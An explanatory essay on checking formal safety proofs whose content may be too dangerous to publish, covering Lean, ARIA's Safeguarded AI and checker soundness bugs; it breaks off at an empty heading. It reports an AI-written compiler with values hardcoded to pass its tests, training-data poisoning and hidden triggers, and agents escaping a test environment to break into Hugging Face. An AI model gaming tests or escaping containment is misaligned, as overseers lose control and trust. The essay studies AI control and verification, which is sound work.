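# Checking Safety Proofs That Are Too Dangerous to Publish

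## Safety proofs and the problem of dangerous content

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a design, such as a program, a computer chip or an aircraft's control system, does what its makers claim. Engineers write the claim in a formal language, find a proof of it, and have a small program check the proof step by step. A safety proof is a formal, machine-checkable proof that a design meets a stated safety requirement in a stated model of the world. A competitor, a regulator or a hostile government doesn't have to trust the author, because each can run the check again and get the same result.

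All of that assumes that they have the proof. This is rarely a problem in mathematics and open-source software, because authors publish their proofs. But a reader could also learn from some safety proofs, or from the models they rest on, how to cause the harm that the proofs rule out. Publishing such a proof spreads dangerous knowledge, while withholding it means asking people to take the safety claim on trust, which the proof was meant to make unnecessary.

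### What a proof covers that a test does not

File compression makes a good first example. A compressor rewrites a file in a shorter form, a decompressor restores it, and users count on getting back exactly what they put in. Countless programs rely for this on zlib, a compression library written in C. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean (a programming language in which people can also write proofs), set an AI agent to convert zlib into Lean and prove the result correct. The agent ran on Claude, a general-purpose model with no special training in theorem proving, and worked with little human guidance. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, gives the main theorem. In ordinary notation it reads:

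decompress(compress(*d*, *l*)) = *d*, for every file *d* smaller than 1 GiB and every compression level *l*.

A tester would check the same claim by compressing some files, decompressing them and comparing the results with the originals, but most possible files would remain untested. There are 256¹⁰ different files of just ten bytes, about 1.2 × 10²⁴, and a machine that tested a billion of them every second would need some 38 million years to test them all. The theorem covers all of these files and all longer files up to the limit.

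A finite proof can cover an unlimited number of cases, as a toy compressor shows. Suppose it replaces each run of identical letters with the letter and a count, so that "aaab" becomes "a3 b1". The claim to prove is that expanding a compressed file always restores the original. An empty file compresses to nothing and expands to nothing, so the claim holds for files with no runs. Now suppose that it holds for every file with *n* runs, and take a file with *n* + 1. The compressor writes a letter and a count for the first run, then compresses the rest. The expander writes that letter the right number of times, then expands the rest, which comes back intact because it has only *n* runs. So the claim holds for *n* + 1 runs, and by repetition for any number, without anyone having to examine an actual file.

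A derivation is an argument of this kind, written out so that every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The program that accepts or rejects it is the checker. De Moura says a good checker is a few thousand lines of code, small enough for people to audit completely. Everything else, including the AI that found the proof, can be opaque. A flaw in the checker would still be serious, so several groups have written their own. A presentation from the Lean project, Lean (2026), lists checkers in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and a public site where anyone can submit another.

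But the guarantee covers only what the theorem states. The AI chose the 1 GiB limit because it made the proof easier to finish, not for any reason to do with compression. By June 2026 Lean was presenting a version in which the user picks the limit. Neither version requires the compressed file to be smaller than the original, so two programs that returned their input unchanged would satisfy the formula. A design's specification is the formal statement of what it must always or never do, and a proof is worth little to someone who has not read the specification.

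### World models and certificates

Compression happens inside a computer, where the rules are known. A safety claim about a physical system also needs a mathematical description of the surroundings, called a world model. For example, a water tank overflows above 10 metres. Its controller reads the level once a minute and opens the inlet for the next minute only if the level is below 8 metres. The specification is that the level never exceeds 10 metres. The world model is that an open inlet raises the level by at most 1 metre a minute and that no water arrives any other way.

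The number 9 and the claim that the level never passes 9 metres are enough to show that the tank is safe. A checker must then confirm three small things. First, the level starts at 9 metres or less, which is an assumption about how the operators fill the tank. Second, if the level is at or below 9 at one reading, it stays there until the next, because it can gain only a metre from below 8, and the inlet is shut from 8 upwards. Third, 9 is less than 10.

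The number 9 is a certificate, data supplied with a claim that lets a simple program confirm the claim. In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Dalrymple (2024) calls for a checking procedure simple enough for people to understand and verify by hand. Finding a certificate may be very hard, but confirming one is comparatively easy. For a power grid controlled by a neural network, finding one may take a great deal of machine learning.

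If someone takes the lid off the tank and it rains, the tank can overflow even though no step of the proof is wrong, because the world model left out the rain. The statement a safety proof establishes therefore always includes the specification, the world model and every other assumption. To rely on the proof, an outsider has to confirm that the derivation holds, that the statement fits reality, and that the tank someone actually built is the one in the proof.

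### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes holding advanced AI systems to this standard. The paper calls a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. The world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

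Under their definition, the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should include every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, should err on the side of caution by allowing for more than can really happen. The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system obeys the specification for all inputs. The next strongest is a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation, followed by an estimate of such a limit that becomes accurate only as computing time grows. An estimate leaves an outsider much less to recheck, so the stronger guarantees are the ones that matter for the problem of dangerous proofs.

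Why not just test AI systems thoroughly? Dalrymple and colleagues answer that testers can find failures but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users found ways around its precautions within a day of release. A malicious developer could even plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect. They also point to bridges: about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. (The bridges are a case for theory in general. No machine checked a proof about them.)

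One of their examples is a self-driving car that covers a million miles without intervention. It probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. This is a fair objection to testing, but it also applies to any proof whose world model contains only calm drivers. The proof's real advantage is that its statement must include the assumption about drivers, so critics who can read the statement can find the assumption and object to it.

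### Why AI authors make outside checking matter more

Until recently few people faced these questions, because the proofs took too much work for most people to produce. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for research proposals on cybersecurity, gives figures for two well-known cases. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and roughly 100,000 lines of proof. AI has reduced the work required. When Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave off-the-shelf models 12,504 formal specifications in 2025, the models produced verified programs for 82 per cent of the tasks in one verification language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in Lean. Because these were 2025 models, the figures are best read as a minimum for what newer models can do.

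Proofs are becoming easier to produce just as people have less reason to trust the designs they are given. De Moura describes an AI-written C compiler that contained fixed values chosen to pass its tests, and he warns that an attacker who poisons a model's training data could slip subtle weaknesses into everything the model writes. Reading the code is a poor defence if there is far more of it than anyone can read. A proof helps because a small checker can confirm it no matter who or what produced it. As ARIA puts it, "speed from AI does not require trust in AI." Mathematicians already benefit from this, and de Moura says in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that they most love Lean for letting them work with people they have never met.

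De Moura also claims that a proof cannot be gamed. He created Lean and has an interest in its adoption, and the claim is too strong. An AI system cannot trick a sound checker into accepting a bad derivation, but if it also drafts the specification, it can prove something true and useless. For example, it could prove that decompression restores the original data for a compressor that compresses nothing. ARIA acknowledges in its call that specifications may be incomplete and that the list of anticipated attacks may omit real ones. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Nora Ammann, who became director of ARIA's programme after Dalrymple, calls it "genuinely hard" to get specifications and assumptions right for a real system.

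So even when machines do the derivation, people still have to read the statement and judge it. The vendor's own staff should not be the only ones who do this. De Moura sees a conflict of interest wherever one company supplies both the AI and its verification. The people with the least reason to believe the author have the most reason to check the statement, and they need to see it in enough detail to notice omissions such as the missing rain.

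### Information hazards

There is a serious case for keeping dangerous content secret. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the problem in his 2011 paper *Information Hazards*, which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. A mild example is a review that reveals the murderer in a detective novel. The review spoils the surprise only because it is accurate, and the reviewer cannot take it back once people have read it.

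The definition concerns risk, and much useful knowledge, such as the contents of chemistry textbooks, carries some risk. Calling a document an information hazard gives a reason against publishing it, but the reasons for publishing may be stronger. In a safety proof, the same pages often provide both kinds of reason. A world model good enough to prove that an accident cannot happen may be good enough to help someone plan one, and the more completely it lists the conditions for safety, the more both outside critics and attackers can learn from it.

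### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA has had to write rules for this situation. In his thesis for Safeguarded AI, Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper", a system that would let an autonomous AI act only within agreed limits. Frontier models would help build a world model and specifications, search for proofs, and supply certificates to a formally verified checker. Candidate applications included electricity grids, clinical trials and epidemic control.

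The thesis contains two commitments that are in tension. Dalrymple wrote that world models "must be audited by teams of humans" because the certification of the whole system depends on them. But the programme's machine-learning work was to take place in a single, well-secured British organisation, and much of that research "will not be public by default". A board would decide whether to publish algorithms, models or code. Its sole mission would be to keep the benefits to humanity substantially above the risks.

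These commitments do not strictly contradict each other. The secrecy rule covered machine-learning research, not proofs or world models as such, and a team of humans can audit a document in private. Dalrymple also had in mind a more general danger than a leaked blueprint. A method for making AI systems reliably obey any specification would serve whoever wrote the specification, including people who had not consulted anyone affected by it. Even so, the closed organisation was to develop both the AI that helped to write the world models and the AI that certified safety against them, so outsiders would have had to judge a model without knowing much about the system that drafted it.

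The arrangement never came into force. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from November 2025, Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would soon supply many of the needed capabilities anyway. ARIA stopped the selection of the closed organisation and moved the £18 million to an open-source toolkit for modelling and proof. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page gives the further reason that events had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk, dual-use AI might not become openly available.

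In late 2026 the programme is therefore more open, and it now concentrates on cybersecurity. It has £59 million in funding and runs until the end of 2027. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight new projects to see whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. A further call for proposals was open on a rolling basis, with a cut-off of 31 October, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page. Under Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the second version of the thesis, tools are open-source or permissively licensed by default, while applications may contain proprietary or sensitive parts.

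The conflict remains without the closed laboratory, but it now concerns the proofs themselves. Ammann observes that a proof's value depends on how many parties are willing to act on it. Its assurance must therefore survive being passed between organisations, and recipients need good reason to believe that the proof concerns the system in front of them. Yet in some settings the producers cannot share sensitive information along with the proof. She wants certificates that outsiders can check independently without seeing that information, and names several techniques that might help, though she says adapting them requires further work.

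When an author withholds a safety proof, how much of its assurance is lost, and for whom? A government inspector may see the whole proof, a customer a summary, and a rival state nothing, but all three will be told that the design is safe. The question matters in practice to anyone who holds such a proof and to everyone who lives near what it describes.

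## What independent checking of a proof consists of

People who say they have checked a safety proof may have done any of three things. Suppose a warehouse keeps twenty chemicals in two rooms. Some pairs react violently, and the owner claims that no such pair shares a room. He provides a list of the reacting pairs and a plan that assigns each chemical to a room. A clerk who knows no chemistry can check that the plan separates every pair on the list. A chemist can check whether the list is complete and whether fumes could travel between the rooms through the ventilation. An inspector can visit the warehouse and check whether the chemicals are stored according to the plan.

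The clerk does a derivation check, which confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. The chemist does a statement audit: she judges whether the specification, the world model and the assumptions fit the real world. The inspector does an artefact match, which confirms that the thing built or run is the thing the proof describes. A proof has independent checkability if people who don't trust its author can carry out all three checks themselves. In the warehouse, they would need the list of violent reactions to do it. (The list would also interest an arsonist.)

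| Check | What the checker must see | Skill it takes | Errors it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation check | The exact formal statement, and the derivation or certificate | Running a small program, and enough logic to read that program | Invalid steps, forgotten cases |
| Statement audit | The specification, world model and assumptions, in a form people can read | Knowledge of the field, and of the formal language | Missing hazards, false assumptions, requirements that are trivial or wrong |
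| Artefact match | The design in the proof, and the thing in use | Engineering: rebuilding software, inspecting hardware, testing | Substituted versions, unverified parts, faults from compilers or factories |

### Certifying algorithms

The clerk's job is easy because the owner supplied the plan. Computer scientists call the warehouse problem testing whether a graph is bipartite, and *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) uses it as the first example of a program that returns evidence with every answer. An ordinary program would answer only yes or no, and its user would have to trust that it had no bugs. A certifying program that answers yes also returns a plan. If it answers no, it returns a ring of chemicals with an odd number of members, such as A, B and C, where A reacts with B, B with C, and C with A. If A goes in the first room, B must go in the second and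 C in the first, where it would react with A, so no plan can work.

To find this evidence, the program puts one chemical in the first room, everything that reacts with it in the second, everything that reacts with those in the first, and so on. For each new chemical, it records which earlier one determined its room. Then it checks every reacting pair. If both chemicals in a pair are in the same room, it traces each back to the first chemical, and the two trails together with the pair contain an odd ring.

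The user doesn't need to know any of this, or the theorem that every impossible case contains an odd ring. The three-line argument about A, B and C is enough. The evidence therefore protects against a mistaken method as well as a programming error. Besides a simple checker, McConnell and colleagues require that the user can easily see why the certificate proves the answer. They knew of more than a hundred certifying algorithms in 2010.

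But each of these certificates covers one answer to one question. If the warehouse receives a new chemical, the owner needs a new plan. A safety proof usually covers every situation the world model allows, so its checker has to follow general reasoning, not just compare two lists.

### The de Bruijn criterion

Formal logic makes independent checking possible by reducing all reasoning to a few fixed rules. One rule lets anyone who has established "A" and "if A then B" write down "B". A checker only has to decide whether a given text is a proof of a given statement. A program can always do this, although no program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof.

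The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn built Automath, one of the first computer systems for checking proofs, in the late 1960s. In *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, Barendregt and Wiedijk define the de Bruijn criterion, which a proof system meets if sceptics can check its proofs independently with a small program. A proof may take up several megabytes, but the rules are few, so the checker is small enough for a logician to inspect by hand.

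To check a proof independently, a sceptic needs to receive the proof object. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, distinguishes the proof object, the complete low-level construction that the proof software generates, from the script, the high-level instructions that people write for the software. The independent checker reads the proof object and ignores the script, so a sceptic who wholly distrusts the author can write the checker and then has to trust only that program and the logic itself.

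Not all proof software produces a proof object. Robin Milner designed LCF in the 1970s, when a complete proof could easily fill a computer's memory, so the software discards each step after carrying it out and keeps only the theorem. Its programming language guarantees that only the rules of logic can create a theorem. With no proof object to check, a reviewer must rerun the author's script in software of the same design and trust its kernel, the core of the program that applies the rules.

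Barendregt coined the criterion's name in 1997, in a passage quoted on the website pqnelson. In the same passage he wrote that proof objects "should be public", a standard that a withheld proof breaks.

### Proof-carrying code

In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee applied the same idea to a practical problem in computer security. An operating system can run much faster if it lets users insert their own code into its core, called the kernel, but malicious code there could take over the machine. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* describes their scheme, proof-carrying code. The operating system first publishes a safety policy, which might forbid a program to write outside its own memory. The user then supplies the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The operating system checks the proof and, if the check succeeds, runs the program with no further supervision.

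The kernel checks the proof without cryptography or any outside authority, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the program. If someone alters the program or the proof in transit, the check usually fails. If it still succeeds, the program the kernel received obeys the policy.

In this arrangement, the people at risk write the specification, so they don't have to audit somebody else's. The proof is also about the exact file the machine will run, which takes care of much of the artefact match. Few safety proofs have either advantage. A laboratory that withholds its design will probably have written the specification too, and a proof about a pathogen-handling facility still leaves someone to check that the building matches the design in the proof.

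According to *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, by Appel, Michael and colleagues, the receiver still has to trust the logic, the formal definition of safety and the checker. They built a minimal checker to reduce how much the receiver must trust. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, by Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), extends the scheme from programs to individual answers from AI systems, such as tax calculations. It leaves out of scope whether the specification is correct and the inputs are authentic, which is reasonable for a checking scheme, but somebody still has to ensure both.

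### A false theorem that passed two checkers

Proof checkers are programs, so they can have bugs. The most serious is a soundness bug, which makes a checker accept a proof of something false. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a checker that accepts a proof of one contradiction can be led to accept any statement, including that any given design is safe.

Lean, the proof language from the compression example, had such a bug in July 2026. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a file, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to refute the Collatz conjecture. Lothar Collatz conjectured that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Nobody has proved or refuted this in almost a century. Because of the bug, Lean accepted the file. A slightly outdated version of nanoda, a checker that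 another programmer had written independently in a different language, also accepted it.

skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, reproduces much of the explanation by Lean's developers. Lean lets users define new kinds of data. For certain nested definitions, the kernel built an auxiliary definition from which unused parameters disappeared before the kernel had checked them. An attacker could put an ill-formed expression there. Lean's normal input route would have caught it, but a program could bypass that route and send the definition straight to the kernel. Nanoda did check that spot. It had an unrelated bug elsewhere, however, and Kumar's file contained an expression that exploited both. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour.

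The developers concluded that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed a different bug in each of two programs, and the one in nanoda had already been fixed. This is convincing for honest mistakes, since an accidental error is very unlikely to slip past both programs through unrelated bugs. But an attacker can look for both bugs and combine them. Lean (2026) acknowledges this in the release notes and advises anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update both programs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

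Having many checkers also helps less than one might expect. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its author had adapted that part from the official version. Lean, which runs the public site that hosts the checkers, describes lean4lean there as "not really an independent implementation". A second checker is useful because different people make different mistakes, so a translation of the first one adds little.

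According to *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel during the entire history of Lean 3, the previous version. But a week before the Collatz affair, Lean fixed a different soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean has also documented a later release that fixed more. The older kernel may have been better, but it is at least as likely that strong AI models have made searching for these bugs much easier. Lean's developers are not unusually careless. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof systems.

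There are also flaws outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) presented an implausibly short proof of a theorem that took Andrew Wiles years to prove, and Lean showed its usual signs of success. The bug was in a low-level function that cuts up text. Some Lean proofs rely on running compiled code, and anyone who accepts them has to trust the compiler and functions like this one as well as the kernel. Even with an external checker, ammkrn's list of what must be trusted still includes the logic, the programmers who wrote the checker, and the compiler or interpreter that runs it. The user also has to trust the operating system and the hardware.

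Derivation checks are still worth doing, because a few thousand lines of heavily attacked code deserve much more trust than an unknown author. But the bugs show that a check should be repeated when a bug is fixed. Anyone can recheck a published proof that same day. If the author withholds the proof, only the people who hold it can recheck it, and everyone else has to trust that they did.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's argument

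If a check does not depend on trusting the author, the author might even be an AI system that wants to deceive its users. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, build a whole approach to controlling advanced AI on this possibility. Their argument has five main premises:

1. No AI system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement or do what is provably impossible.
2. Finding a proof may be extremely hard, but checking one is cheap. A checker for the Metamath system takes up 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.
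3. A check depends on the proof and not on its author's motives, so it gives the same result whether the AI that wrote the proof is helpful or hostile.
4. If a system has no proof of safety, there is some way to make it unsafe, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it.
5. People can keep the specification in their own hands, with AI assistance, and build secure hardware that refuses to run any program without a valid proof. AI may write the program and the proof, but not the checker.

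They conclude that people could safely use even a superintelligent system, and that this is the only route that guarantees control.

The central claim, about motives, is right. An AI system's intentions are hard to discover, and checking a derivation makes it unnecessary to discover them. But the argument moves from what is provable to what a machine accepts, and the two can differ. Two checkers accepted a falsehood from Kumar's file, although the file did not prove it. Tegmark and Omohundro do insist on a security mindset and treat the hardware that checks proofs as the core of their scheme, but their guarantee is still only as reliable as the particular program and chip that do the checking.

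The premise about missing proofs gives a reason to want proofs, but it does not show that every system without a known proof is unsafe. It is based on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, some sequence of states violates the property. But engineers can rarely know that no proof exists. They know only that they have not found one, and a safe system may have a proof too long for anyone to find.

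In their proposal for guaranteed safe AI, Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, rank methods of verification by strength. They give the highest rank to proofs concise enough for people to read, but they waive that requirement for formal proofs in a footnote. They write that people need to understand only the verifier, which may be a few hundred lines of code, and not the system or the proof.

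People don't have to read a proof to check its derivation, even if it is a million lines long, but they still have to understand the statement it proves. Lean has a procedure for checking proofs from authors who may be malicious, explicitly including "unaligned AI". The receiver first writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment. A tool called Comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation, replays it through the checkers, and confirms that it proves the receiver's statement rather than a similar-looking one. According to its documentation, Comparator also confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms. These checks are meaningful only if the receiver has written down the right statement, which no checker can confirm.

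### Whether proofs need readers

People strongly resisted the idea of relying on proofs they hadn't read long before AI wrote any. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, explain it to each other, simplify it, generalise it and use the result in other work, never because of the proof alone. This process also tends to expose errors. The three observed that nobody had written out a full formal deduction for almost all theorems, and they thought nobody ever would.

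De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that no one will read proofs about programs for pleasure or discuss them over lunch, because these proofs are enormously long and contain no interesting ideas. They said that a programmer who gets only the word "verified" from a machine has no more reason to believe in the program than before. They also pointed out that what people want from a program starts as an informal wish, and that the step from the wish to a formal specification must itself be informal.

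Barendregt and Wiedijk agree that mathematicians came to depend on social validation, but they describe this as a decline. In ancient Greece, mathematics had the "democratic virtue" that anyone, even a slave, could follow a proof. In the nineteenth century, some proofs became so complex that only specialists could check them, which left outsiders with no way to tell when the specialists were wrong. Twelve referees examined Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and most other mathematicians take their word for it. The classification of the finite simple groups ran to 10,000 pages and relied on "well-known" results, some of which turned out to be false. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's faulty proof of the four colour theorem for years.

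The length and dullness of program proofs matter much less than De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought, because a machine can check every step of a derivation, however long or tedious. They were also wrong to predict that nobody would write out formal deductions. Barendregt and Wiedijk estimated that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took a week, and AI systems have since taken over much of that work.

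A machine can check a proof without establishing that its definitions and theorems are formulated correctly. Paulson, who has spent decades building proof software, considers this the most important remaining concern. If the definitions and theorems are wrong, he writes, "the proofs mean nothing". He complains particularly about computer security, where researchers have often set up their models in a dubious way that favours the result they want. Catching this takes a critical reader who knows the subject, and preferably several who disagree with each other.

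Paulson gives another reason to let those readers see more than the statement. In a legible proof, readers can notice a wrong definition because the steps don't follow the expected line of reasoning. For example, a proof that a reactor never overheats should use the cooling system. If it doesn't, the reader may discover that someone has defined "overheats" so that it cannot happen. Publishing the statement but hiding the derivation removes this clue, even if a trustworthy machine has confirmed every step.

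### The VIPER dispute

In the 1980s, Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a defence research laboratory, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for uses in which a failure could kill people. Its promoters presented the design as mathematically proven. They described it at several levels, from an abstract specification of what each instruction should do down to the electronic circuit, and claimed that each level correctly implemented the one above.

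Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge did much of the formal proof. Her work connected the more abstract levels but did not reach the circuit, where the designers relied on other methods, including simulation. In a 1989 paper, *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, she warned against reading too much into the word "verified". She argued that a proof relates one description to another, so it can't show that a physical chip matches its description or that the specification captures what its users intended.

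NASA was interested in the chip and commissioned a review from Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt of Computational Logic, an American company. They too found no complete formal proof from the top-level specification down to the circuit. In 1991 Charter Technologies, which had licensed VIPER, sued the Ministry of Defence over the claims made for the design. Charter went into liquidation before the trial, so the courts never ruled on what counts as a proof.

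The dispute was about the gap between what Cohn's proof established and what the promoters claimed for it, not about an invalid step in the derivation, so a better checker would not have prevented it. To identify the gap, the critics had to see the specifications at each level and know which links between them were formal. A certificate with the verdict "proof valid" would have been accurate but would not have revealed the gap. Buyers of a withheld design can't see such a gap either, unless someone shows them exactly what the proof does and does not cover.

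### Bugs in verified systems

VIPER's promoters had claimed more than the proof covered. Even when the claims are careful, the finished product contains parts that no theorem describes. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca, Kaiyuan Zhang and colleagues examined this problem in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems whose developers had supplied machine-checked proofs. Distributed systems are hard to get right because they spread work over several computers that must stay consistent even when messages get lost and machines crash. The researchers read the code and specifications and tested the running systems.

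They found 16 bugs, including some that crashed servers and some that gave users wrong results. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found no error in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

This result supports both sides. The proofs eliminated the hardest errors, those in the protocols themselves. But every proof relied on assumptions about the surrounding software, such as how it reads and writes data, and most of the bugs occurred where those assumptions were false. A perfect derivation check would have missed at least 14 of the 16 bugs. Fonseca and colleagues then built a toolkit for testing the boundaries between verified and unverified code, and it could detect 13 of the bugs automatically. So artefact matching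 is not hopelessly laborious for someone who can run the system.

Something similar happened in 2026 to the verified compression library from the earlier example. The blog kirancodes describes how its author had an AI agent spend a weekend attacking the library with several bug-finding tools. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory vulnerability in the verified code. It did find a way to make the library's unverified archive parser fail, and a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs. Neither bug contradicted the theorem that decompression restores the original file.

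Hardware adds further gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack in which a manufacturer adds a tiny hidden capacitor to a processor. Each time the processor runs a certain rare instruction, the capacitor charges a little, and once full it gives the attacker access. The design files are flawless, so anyone who reads only those will approve the chip. To find the capacitor, an inspector needs the chip itself and a design detailed enough to show that the capacitor does not belong there.

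## Where dangerous knowledge sits in a verified design

A chip drawing detailed enough to reveal a hidden capacitor would also help a saboteur decide where to put one. Most documents that come with a safety proof can help both checkers and attackers in this way, but some are much more dangerous than others. An author who treats them all as equally dangerous will withhold far more than necessary.

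### A heated tank

Suppose a factory keeps a tank of liquid at a set temperature, and let *x* be the number of degrees by which the tank is too warm (negative if it is too cold). Left alone, the tank drifts back towards the set temperature at a rate of half the deviation per minute. A controller can also heat or cool it, at a rate *u* of at most 1 degree a minute. The world model is therefore

*x*′ = −0.5*x* + *u*, with |*u*| ≤ 1,

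where *x*′ is the rate at which *x* changes. The tank starts within 1 degree of the set temperature. The specification is that *x* never reaches 5, because at 5 the liquid spoils.

The certificate is the function *B*(*x*) = *x*² − 9. Engineers call such a function a barrier certificate, and Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025), in *BarrierBench*, give three conditions that it must meet:

1. *B* is zero or less wherever the system may start. For the tank, *x*² is at most 1 there, so *B* is at most −8.
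2. *B* is positive wherever the system is unsafe. For the tank, *x* is at least 5 there, so *B* is at least 16.
3. *B* is falling wherever it equals zero, which for the tank means at *x* = 3 and *x* = −3. *B* changes at the rate 2*x* · *x*′ = −*x*² + 2*xu*. At those two points −*x*² is −9 and 2*xu* is at most 6, so *B* falls at a rate of at least 3.

To spoil the liquid, the temperature would have to raise *B* past zero, but *B* is always decreasing when it equals zero. So the tank is safe whatever the controller does within its limit.

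### The certificate

A rival who steals only the formula *x*² − 9 can't do much with it, because it doesn't contain the temperature at which the liquid spoils, the cooling rate or the heater's limit. Even the 9 is fairly arbitrary, since *x*² − *c*² works for any *c* greater than 2 and less than 5.

A tighter certificate reveals slightly more. Under full heating the tank approaches 2 degrees without reaching it, so publishing *x*² − 4.01 nearly reveals how hot the tank can get. According to *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013), a more expressive certificate approximates the reachable states more closely, which makes a proof more likely to succeed. A hard problem may therefore require a revealing certificate, even though a loose one is enough for an easy problem.

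Hiding the certificate usually protects little. If the world model and specification are public, other people can look for a certificate of their own. Taheri and colleagues had language models do this for 100 small systems. The model proposed a certificate, a solver searched for a point that violated one of the conditions, and the model used that point to revise its proposal. Claude Sonnet 4 found valid certificates for 90 systems with this method, compared with 41 from a single prompt. ChatGPT-4o found them for 46 systems with this method and 17 from a single prompt. Both models are long out of date. However, these systems had at most eight variables, and a certificate for a large industrial plant could take much more work to find again.

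### The world model and the specification

Anyone who has both the world model and the specification can work out how to spoil the liquid. Suppose somebody installs a stronger heater and holds *u* constant. The temperature settles where heating and cooling balance, at *x* = 2*u*, so only a sustained input above 2.5 spoils the liquid. A tank that starts at the set temperature is 2*u*(1 − e^(−*t*/2)) degrees too warm after *t* minutes. An input of 3 therefore takes about 3.6 minutes to reach 5 degrees, while a one-minute burst at that input raises the temperature by only 2.4 degrees.

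For this calculation, a saboteur needs the specification to know that 5 degrees is too warm and the model to work out how to reach that temperature. An author might therefore publish one and keep the other secret, although a saboteur can often guess a missing specification. Most people know roughly what spoils milk, for example. An author can also write the specification as permitted behaviour, such as "*x* stays between −3 and 3", which leaves out the temperature at which the liquid spoils.

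A more conservative model gives a saboteur slightly less precise instructions. The proof still works if the author claims only that the tank drifts back at a rate of at least 0.4 times the deviation. A saboteur who relied on that figure would expect an input just over 2 to be enough and would fail, but he could try again with more heat.

### The assumptions

If a proof is valid, any successful attack must contradict at least one of its hypotheses. Jaeger and Hardin (2009), in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, call this "a good heuristic" for attacking proven systems. Someone who reads the proof about the tank can see that tampering with the controller's program is pointless as long as the heater respects its limit, so the heater is the better target.

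The limit |*u*| ≤ 1 is also a stronger assumption than it looks, because it applies to the heat the tank receives, not the heat the controller requests. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) gives several reasons the two can differ, including delays, noise and the rounding of commands. Engineers have to establish how large the difference can get, and the proof assumes their answer is correct.

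Other assumptions are implicit. Jaeger and Hardin describe a device that stores cryptographic keys and must never disclose them. It encrypts and decrypts messages and can export a key in encrypted form for use in another device. If a model treats encrypted messages and encrypted keys as different types of data, one can prove that no sequence of commands reveals a key. The real device could not distinguish them, so a user could export an encrypted key and have the device decrypt it as if it were a message.

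In *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, Kang and Kim (2026) find a similar gap in the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The environment's one component with limited internet access was a software package registry. The testers had treated it as a channel for fetching packages, but the agents could also make it send requests from the server. Kang and Kim point out that a proof based on the testers' model would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

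The assumptions are the hardest part of a proof to withhold without weakening the audit, because attackers and honest auditors both look for assumptions that are false in practice.

### Lemmas and failed proofs

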